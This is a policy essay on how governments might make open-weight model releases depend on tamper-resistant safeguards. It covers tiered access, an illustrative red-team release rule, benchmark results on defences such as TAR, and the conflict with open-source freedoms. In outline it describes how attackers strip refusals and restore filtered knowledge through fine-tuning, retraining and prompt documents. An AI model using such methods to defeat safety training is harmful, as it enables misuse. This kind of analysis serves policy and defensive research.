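In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organisation, propose that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models could remain freely downloadable. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Others might experiment with it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to the weights. A model that its developer could not release safely "must not be released at all".

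Özcan and colleagues argue for a shared standard with an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on a general index. They concede that the index does not measure the same thing as Anthropic's risk tests, but without a common standard, one company can publish what another considers too dangerous.

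Özcan and colleagues want government AI institutes to develop the thresholds and tests, and suggest that developers present a safety case, a structured argument that a model meets a defined standard. Durable safeguards are one way for a model to qualify for a more open release under their proposal. They describe TAR and methods for removing knowledge from a trained model as promising but at an early stage. They set no numerical threshold or attack budget, so a developer could not use the proposal to work out which tier its model belongs in. Verified access also depends on every recipient keeping the weights secret, which did not happen with Meta's first LLaMA model.

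Several proposals in 2026 would give governments or testers a bigger role before models are released. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the voluntary American review should no longer exempt open-weight models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft US Senate bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Officials could use this power to demand durable safeguards, but they would first have to define "unsafe" for a model that anyone can retrain. Amodei called for safety tests and denied that Anthropic wanted to ban open-weight models (eWeek, *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*).

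Others want lighter rules. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations asked for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. Slater adds that safety proposals often assume one company controls how people use its product, which is rarely true of open-source software. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbor for open weights. A safe harbor protects a company from legal action if it meets certain conditions, which could include passing a tampering test.

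### An illustrative rule

A usable rule has to specify which ability is too dangerous, what the attackers have, how long the safeguards must last, who tests them, and what happens if they fail. With invented numbers, it might read:

1. Nobody may publish a model's weights if an attack can raise its score to 50 out of 100 on an agreed test of help with biological weapons.
2. Three teams attack the model before release. Each has three months, $8 million of computing power and any material that the developer filtered out of the training data. They may combine any methods.
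3. The safeguards should hold for three years against an attacker with $1 million of computing power.
4. A government institute chooses the teams, and the developer pays them. The institute must announce the result within four months.
5. If any run reaches 50, the weights stay private. The developer may still offer a monitored service, and may submit the model again after a year with new safeguards.

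The $8 million in the second clause follows from the third. Nobody can test a safeguard against attacks that will be developed over the next three years, but if the cost of an attack halves every year, one that costs $8 million today will cost $1 million by then. Copies of the model will still be circulating after three years, so the regulator has to expect that by then the ability will be commonplace or defences will have improved.

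The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024, text in AGORA) would have required developers to test their own models and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they had complied with the law. The auditor would not have had to attack the model to confirm that a developer had followed its testing plan.

The limit on new submissions matters because tests can miss weaknesses. If a poor safeguard has a 20% chance of passing any one test, and the tests are independent, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five (1 − 0.8^5). Without a limit, a developer could keep resubmitting the model until the teams missed something.

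The deadline protects the developer from a regulator that never decides, and it might also help in an American court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections.

Suppose two developers submit models under this rule. Model A is weak and has ordinary refusal training. Model B is far more capable, and its developer has filtered the training data and added safeguards against fine-tuning.

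| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score as released | 12 | 8 |
| Time the teams needed to remove the refusals | One afternoon | Six weeks |
| Best score of each team | 24, 28, 31 | 38, 46, 57 |
| Decision | Publish | Keep the weights private |

Model B has much better safeguards, but only Model A's developer may publish. The attackers removed Model A's refusals easily and found little behind them. With Model B, the third team trained the model on the missing material and then put relevant documents in the prompt. Small changes to the rule would have let Model B through:

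| Change to the rule | Score that counts for Model B | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | Keep the weights private |
| Each team has only $1 million, with no allowance for falling costs | 44 | Publish |
| The teams' average counts instead of the best run | 47 | Publish |
| The teams may only fine-tune the model | 46 | Publish |
| The threshold is 60 | 57 | Publish |

If a legislature fixed only the threshold, whoever designed the test could still determine the outcome by choosing the budget, the permitted methods and how to count results. Those choices therefore belong in the rule itself, or in regulations that outsiders can challenge.

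### The objection that no dangerous model could pass

Understanding AI pointed out that the only way for a company to comply with SB 1047 might be not to release an open-weight model. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's position, arguing that it would ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

The objection is probably correct for dangerous models at present. A rough estimate based on Maiwald and colleagues' experiments is that restoring filtered knowledge to a trillion-parameter model would cost at most about $26,000, hundreds of times less than the illustrative rule's budget. A legislature that adopted the rule today should expect it to keep every model with the dangerous ability private, and should say so openly.

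Some supporters of SB 1047 accepted that it could stop some releases. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped a release, that was a sign that somebody should have stopped it. Understanding AI replied that people can turn trucks into bombs, but it would be absurd to ban trucks because manufacturers can't guarantee that nobody will.

The comparison works better for hacking than for biological weapons. A model that can attack a network can also help defend one, and Understanding AI suggested that the defensive uses might greatly outweigh the attacks. It was unclear whether a developer sued under SB 1047 could have relied on such benefits. The illustrative rule leaves them out, which is easier to defend if the threshold covers only abilities with few peaceful uses and a potential for mass casualties. A rule on hacking would need to weigh the benefits to defenders.

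Weak models like Model A would still pass, so the rule would not ban all open-weight releases. But as models improve, more of them will reach the threshold, and the rule will restrict more releases even if no one changes it.

### Developers in other countries

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If an American rule requiring tamper resistance kept a domestic model private, an attacker could download a Chinese one. The best American open-weight model trails Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the rule would currently hold back models that probably add little to what attackers already have. It would do more to limit attackers if an American company were about to publish the most capable open-weight model.

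House Science Committee Democrats warned Wiener in August 2024 that developers might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. They noted that Meta had recently withheld advanced models from Europe because of European rules.

A government can apply a rule to foreign companies that do business in its market, as the EU does with the AI Act. It can also regulate the cloud companies that run the largest models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. These measures would not stop someone with enough chips from running a downloaded model.

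Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models. These might draw ordinary users away from less safe ones, but attackers would have no reason to switch. At least China and the United States would need similar rules to cover attackers. DeepSeek's tiers suggest that some Chinese developers might accept a condition on release, though the tiers did not include a tampering test.

### Why a pass might be wrong

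A mistaken official pass could mislead people more than a developer's own claim, because people would trust it more. The risk is greatest while durable safeguards are rare. Suppose developers submit 100 dangerous models, of which only ten have safeguards that will last. The test passes all ten, but also wrongly passes 20% of the other 90. Of the 28 models that pass, 18 have safeguards that will fail after release, so almost two thirds of the passes are wrong.

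To bring that share below one in ten, the test would have to wrongly pass no more than about 1% of the poor safeguards. Testers cannot yet show that they are this reliable. They could estimate their error rate by planting models with known weaknesses among the real submissions and counting how many they miss, but the estimate would not cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

An official could also publish exactly which attacks a model withstood, instead of calling it "safe". That would help customers and other regulators, but it would not protect anyone if releasing the model was a mistake.

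### Whether a capability limit would be enough

A government could instead prohibit the release of any model that is dangerous without its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist tampering. OpenAI applied this kind of limit to gpt-oss. The developer could give testers a copy with its refusals already removed, which would save them weeks of work. Model A would still pass and Model B would still fail. This rule and a tamper-resistance requirement would give different results only for a model that is dangerous without its safeguards but whose safeguards survive the attack. No developer has yet shown that it has such a model.

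The simpler rule is harder to apply to models trained on filtered data. A developer can easily supply a copy without refusals, but not one with the knowledge that filtering kept out. Testers would have to retrain the model on the missing material, so the rule would again need an attack budget. Without that retraining, the test might understate the danger. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology material but not on the documents it had filtered out.

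Like worst-case tests, a capability limit gives developers little reason to invest in durable safeguards. A legislature could start with the limit and add an exception once a safeguard had survived several years of outside attacks on a model of similar size. Waiting too long to add the exception would delay some releases, but adding it too early would allow releases that nobody could undo.

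## Tamper resistance and the freedom to study and modify

Any rule that rewards tamper resistance encourages developers to publish models that users cannot fully change. Supporters of open source consider the freedom to change software a large part of what makes it open. A licence could allow any modification to a model while the model's training makes some modifications fail.

### The freedoms to use, study, modify and share

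The free-software movement has argued since the 1980s that people should control the programs they run. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms, numbered from zero:

- **Freedom 0:** run the program for any purpose.
- **Freedom 1:** study how the program works and change it.
- **Freedom 2:** share copies.
- **Freedom 3:** share modified copies.

People need a program's source code to study and change the program. The GNU Project defines source code as the form people prefer for making changes, and it does not count deliberately obscured code as source code.

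An AI model has no human-written text of this kind, because training produces its weights. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has maintained the standard definition of open source since 1998, and in 2024 it therefore published a separate definition for AI. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* keeps the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The right to modify explicitly includes changing the system's output, which would cover removing refusals.

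A model meets the definition only if its developer publishes the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The OSPO Alliance (2025) named Llama, Mixtral and Granite among the models that do not meet it, and listed OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia as early examples of open-source AI.

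### Permission to make changes that fail

*Structured access* (2022) described the conflict before anyone had built a tamper-resistant language model. The ability to modify is central to open source, but a developer that wants its controls on use to last must also control modification. The developer could keep the weights private, make the model immune to fine-tuning, or run a cloud service that allows only authorised changes.

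According to the GNU Project, a program that rejects some inputs for no good reason can still be free software, because users can remove the code responsible and share the repaired version. Ordinary refusal training fits this principle, since users who dislike the refusals can fine-tune them away. Tamper-resistant training conflicts with it because it is designed to make such fine-tuning fail.

The closest precedent is TiVo, a video recorder that ran the free Linux software but would not start if its owner had modified the software. The GNU Project considers the freedom to change a program "an empty pretense" on such a device. Version 3 of its General Public License, published in 2007, requires makers of consumer products to supply whatever owners need to install modified versions. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, objected to these terms and kept Linux under version 2.

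The GNU Project's definition does not discuss AI models, and TiVo is an imperfect comparison. TiVo's lock was in the hardware, so people could still run modified software on another machine, while a model's tamper resistance is in the weights and remains on any machine that runs them. TiVo also blocked every unauthorised change, whereas a tamper-resistant model is supposed to block only a few.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a lock closer to TiVo's. A gate built into the model compares a value computed from each training example with a fixed threshold, and blocks updates it classifies as harmful. The developer sets the threshold using its own collection of harmful examples. In tests with the gate set to block all of those examples, harmful fine-tuning did not make the models any easier to misuse. A legitimate user whose data fell on the blocked side of the threshold could not train on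 it without bypassing the gate.

A developer that adds tamper resistance to a finished model usually still has the earlier version. If its engineers use that version to build the next model, it is arguably their preferred form for making changes, and the public has received an inferior one. A licence could require the developer to release the earlier version, as GPLv3 requires installation information, but publishing it would make the safeguard pointless.

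### Licence terms, resistant training and missing knowledge

A developer can restrain users by forbidding certain uses in the licence, training the model to resist certain changes, or leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. These affect the four freedoms differently:

| Freedom | Licence forbids some uses | Training resists some changes | Knowledge left out from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
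| Use | Legal limits, but no practical ones | No legal limits, though the model may refuse | No legal limits, though the model knows less |
| Study | Usually no limits | Experiments that require changing the model may fail | No limits |
| Modify | Legal limits if the licence protects safeguards | No legal limits, but some changes fail | No limits, but users must supply the missing material |
| Share | Recipients may have to accept the same terms | No limits | No limits |

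Licence restrictions, such as Meta's ban on removing Llama 3.2's safeguards, conflict most directly with the free-software tradition, which holds that developers must not impose their purposes on users.

Tamper-resistant training restricts anyone who cannot afford to undo it, whatever their motive. A criminal group may well have more money than a university laboratory, so a safeguard expensive enough to stop the group could also stop the laboratory. If an attacker can restore filtered knowledge for less than $100 of computing, a vaccine researcher can too, and the safeguard hardly limits anyone's freedom.

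Leaving knowledge out of a model is the easiest restraint to reconcile with the four freedoms. The models in *Deep Ignorance* contained less knowledge of dangerous biology, but they were not designed to stop people from adding it. DETER, however, combined filtering with repeated adjustments to the weights, and was meant to make the missing knowledge harder to add.

### What resistance costs legitimate users

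TAR, the method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, made models worse at subjects it was not meant to suppress. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell by 7.5 percentage points when TAR suppressed knowledge of hacking, 11.7 for chemistry and 12.6 for biology. When they used TAR to protect refusals instead, the model scored 6.3 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

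They could reduce the damage by giving resistance less weight in training:

| Model | General knowledge | Biology score after attacks, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| TAR, weaker setting | 62.5% | 39.9% |
| TAR, stronger setting | 54.7% | 35.2% |

The weaker setting lowered the general knowledge score by 4.8 points and the attackers' average score by 30.6 points. The stronger setting lowered general knowledge by another 7.8 points, but the attackers' score by only 4.7 more. These averages don't show how well the best attacks worked, so they are more useful for comparing the two settings than for judging how safe either is. Still, they suggest that a developer could spare users much of the loss in general knowledge by accepting slightly less resistance.

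People could still teach these models unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning the biology-restricted model on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on dangerous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Tamirisa and colleagues did not compare this gain with an unprotected model's, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protection made useful fine-tuning harder.

The difficulty is greater for users who work near the restricted subject. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that such users must keep restricted material out of their training data, or the whole model may perform poorly. A law firm could do this without trying, but a hospital training the model on its infectious-disease records might not be able to, because it could not easily tell which ones would trigger the safeguard.

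Newer methods may hinder users less. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that models protected with its method, BECON, had the best or second-best accuracy after harmless fine-tuning in every setting. The tasks were judging the tone of film reviews, sorting news articles and solving school mathematics problems, none close to a dangerous subject. The tests also assumed a hosted service where the provider controls the fine-tuning.

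The largest independent comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying up to 40 settings for each combination of attack and model. Before any attack, Llama 3 protected with TAR scored about 18% on a difficult knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the unprotected version. Eight points of the difference came from answers that were not in the required format, and the rest from wrong answers.

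Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced Llama models' scores on the same test from 38–46% to 7–9%. The test offers up to ten answers per question, so guessing would score roughly the same. Attackers could still make these models comply with harmful requests, but models this badly damaged would be of little help to anyone.

Hossain and colleagues had used the settings recommended by each method's inventors. When they searched for better settings for two of the defences, the loss of ability shrank in five of six cases. One of these defences, Booster, lowered one Llama model's ability by 8 points instead of 14, but it still failed against a full-strength attack. Part of the loss users experience therefore comes from poor tuning, but no defence has yet combined a small loss with strong resistance in these tests.

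### Researchers who need models without refusals

Safety researchers often have to remove a model's refusals in order to study it. Leading AI companies keep versions of their models that never refuse and use them to test their own safety training, according to Zhao and Dong (2025). If a safety-trained model gives a harmful answer similar to that of the version that never refuses, the company knows that its training failed on that request. Outside researchers had no access to such versions, so Zhao and Dong made their own, called Jinx, from popular open-weight models, which they could not have done if those models' refusals had been durable.

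Researchers also need models without refusals to measure dangerous abilities, because an ordinary model refuses to answer many of the questions. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* provides software that helps outsiders remove the refusals. If they could not remove them, they would have to rely on the developer's claims about what the model can do.

Removing refusals can also distort what researchers want to study. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines whether training a model to answer harmful requests makes it behave badly in other ways, such as giving harmful replies to innocent questions. A copy without refusals made by the developer might avoid some of these side effects, but researchers would need the developer's permission to use it, which open weights were supposed to make unnecessary.

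No study has measured how much safety research tamper resistance would prevent. The nearest evidence comes from closed models. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised defenders to keep a capable model ready on their own machines to avoid "guardrail lockout". A private copy would not solve the problem if its refusals to help with hacking were also impossible to remove.

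### Developers' values in other people's models

Refusal training reflects a developer's judgement about what is harmful, and people in another country may judge differently. For example, a clinic might want a model to discuss contraception with teenagers when the developer trained it to decline. Thinking Machines argues that every model carries its trainers' assumptions and biases, and that open weights let other people inspect and revise them. The Open Source Initiative also lists models "aligned with different value systems" among the benefits of open-source AI.

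Tamper resistance could stop users from revising a model's values, since the methods work for whatever behaviour a developer chooses to protect. In tests of political censorship discussed alongside *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, every variant of Alibaba's Qwen was much more censored than a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet trained never to refuse. Users of open-weight models can try to train such censorship away, but a technique that reliably protected refusals about weapons might also protect censorship.

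The GNU Project does not regard a program as free if users are effectively limited to changes that someone else considers improvements. A model whose refusals on many subjects are hard to remove would come close to imposing that limit. A model that resists only training on how to make pathogens more dangerous would leave users free to change almost everything else, including its political slant and tone.

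So far, developers have had little success in making a model's values resistant to tampering. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals than at suppressing knowledge, and filtering did not make models durably polite. Restraints on knowledge currently work best, and they are also the least likely to impose a developer's morals on users.

### The case for narrow resistance

Developers are not obliged to give other people every ability a model could have. The GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* argues that withholding a program mistreats no one, but distributing it without the four freedoms mistreats its users. By the same reasoning, a developer does no wrong by publishing a model that never learned how to enhance a virus. This argument supports filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data better than it supports training a model to resist modification,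 because users of a filtered model receive less but may do anything with it.

Resistance can also help companies that want to fine-tune a model and keep its refusals. Hossain and colleagues scored models' compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. After harmless fine-tuning, an ordinary Llama 3 model averaged 0.35, and one protected by a method called CRL averaged 0.26, with no noticeable loss on the knowledge test. CRL did almost nothing against deliberate attacks, but such a safeguard helps users without taking away their control.

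There is also a political argument for tamper resistance. Lawrence Lessig, who founded Creative Commons and once sat on the board of the Free Software Foundation, now considers open-weight AI uniquely risky. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he compares it to giving away a bomb that nobody can necessarily defuse. If legislators agree, they may restrict open weights in general, which would take far more freedom from users than blocking a few modifications would. Özcan and colleagues argue that developers committed to open weights should treat investing in safeguards as part of openness.

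This bargain depends on safeguards that work. Hossain and colleagues found at least one highly effective attack on every model they tested, including those with added defences. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the attacker's data, training method or starting point one at a time. They found that existing protections were too closely fitted to the attacks their inventors had expected. With safeguards like these, legitimate users would give up some freedom and get little security in return. Legislators might also lose patience with open weights once the safeguards failed.

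Like a legal condition on release, tamper resistance seems a better trade-off for biological weapons than for hacking, which has many more legitimate uses. The few people who need to train a model on enhancing pathogens could seek supervised access elsewhere.

### Whether a tamper-resistant model is still open source

The OSI definition does not mention tamper resistance. A developer could argue that it met the definition by publishing the required materials under a permissive licence, since the definition does not guarantee that every modification will succeed, and all models are easier to change in some ways than in others.

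A critic could reply that a permissive licence may not be enough, because the Open Source Initiative requires developers to release a system "under terms and in a way that grant" the freedoms. The critic could also point to the required materials. The definition gives checkpoints, copies of the model saved at important stages of training, as an example of what a developer might publish, but does not clearly require them. A checkpoint from before the resistance training would let users avoid the safeguard entirely.

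OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* insists that open source is binary and that the test is whether people have the freedoms, so calling a tamper-resistant model "mostly open source" would not satisfy everyone. Under that test, the model's claim to be open source may weaken as its safeguards become more expensive to remove. A safeguard that anyone can remove for $10 hardly deprives users of the freedom to modify the model, but one that withstands $1 million of effort might.

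A filtered model can meet the OSI definition more easily, but meeting it could weaken the safeguard. The developer must publish its filtering code and list the publicly available training data with its sources. An attacker could run the same code on the same sources and keep the documents it rejects. Most would be harmless, but the attacker would have far fewer documents to search for the harmful ones.

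The literal wording of the EU's open-source exemption would cover a tamper-resistant model under a permissive licence, though a regulator might ask whether the right to modify it had any practical effect. Neither the OSI, the European Commission nor a court is known to have ruled on the question. In the EU, the answer would mainly affect weaker models, which least need durable safeguards, because models with systemic risk lose the exemption anyway.
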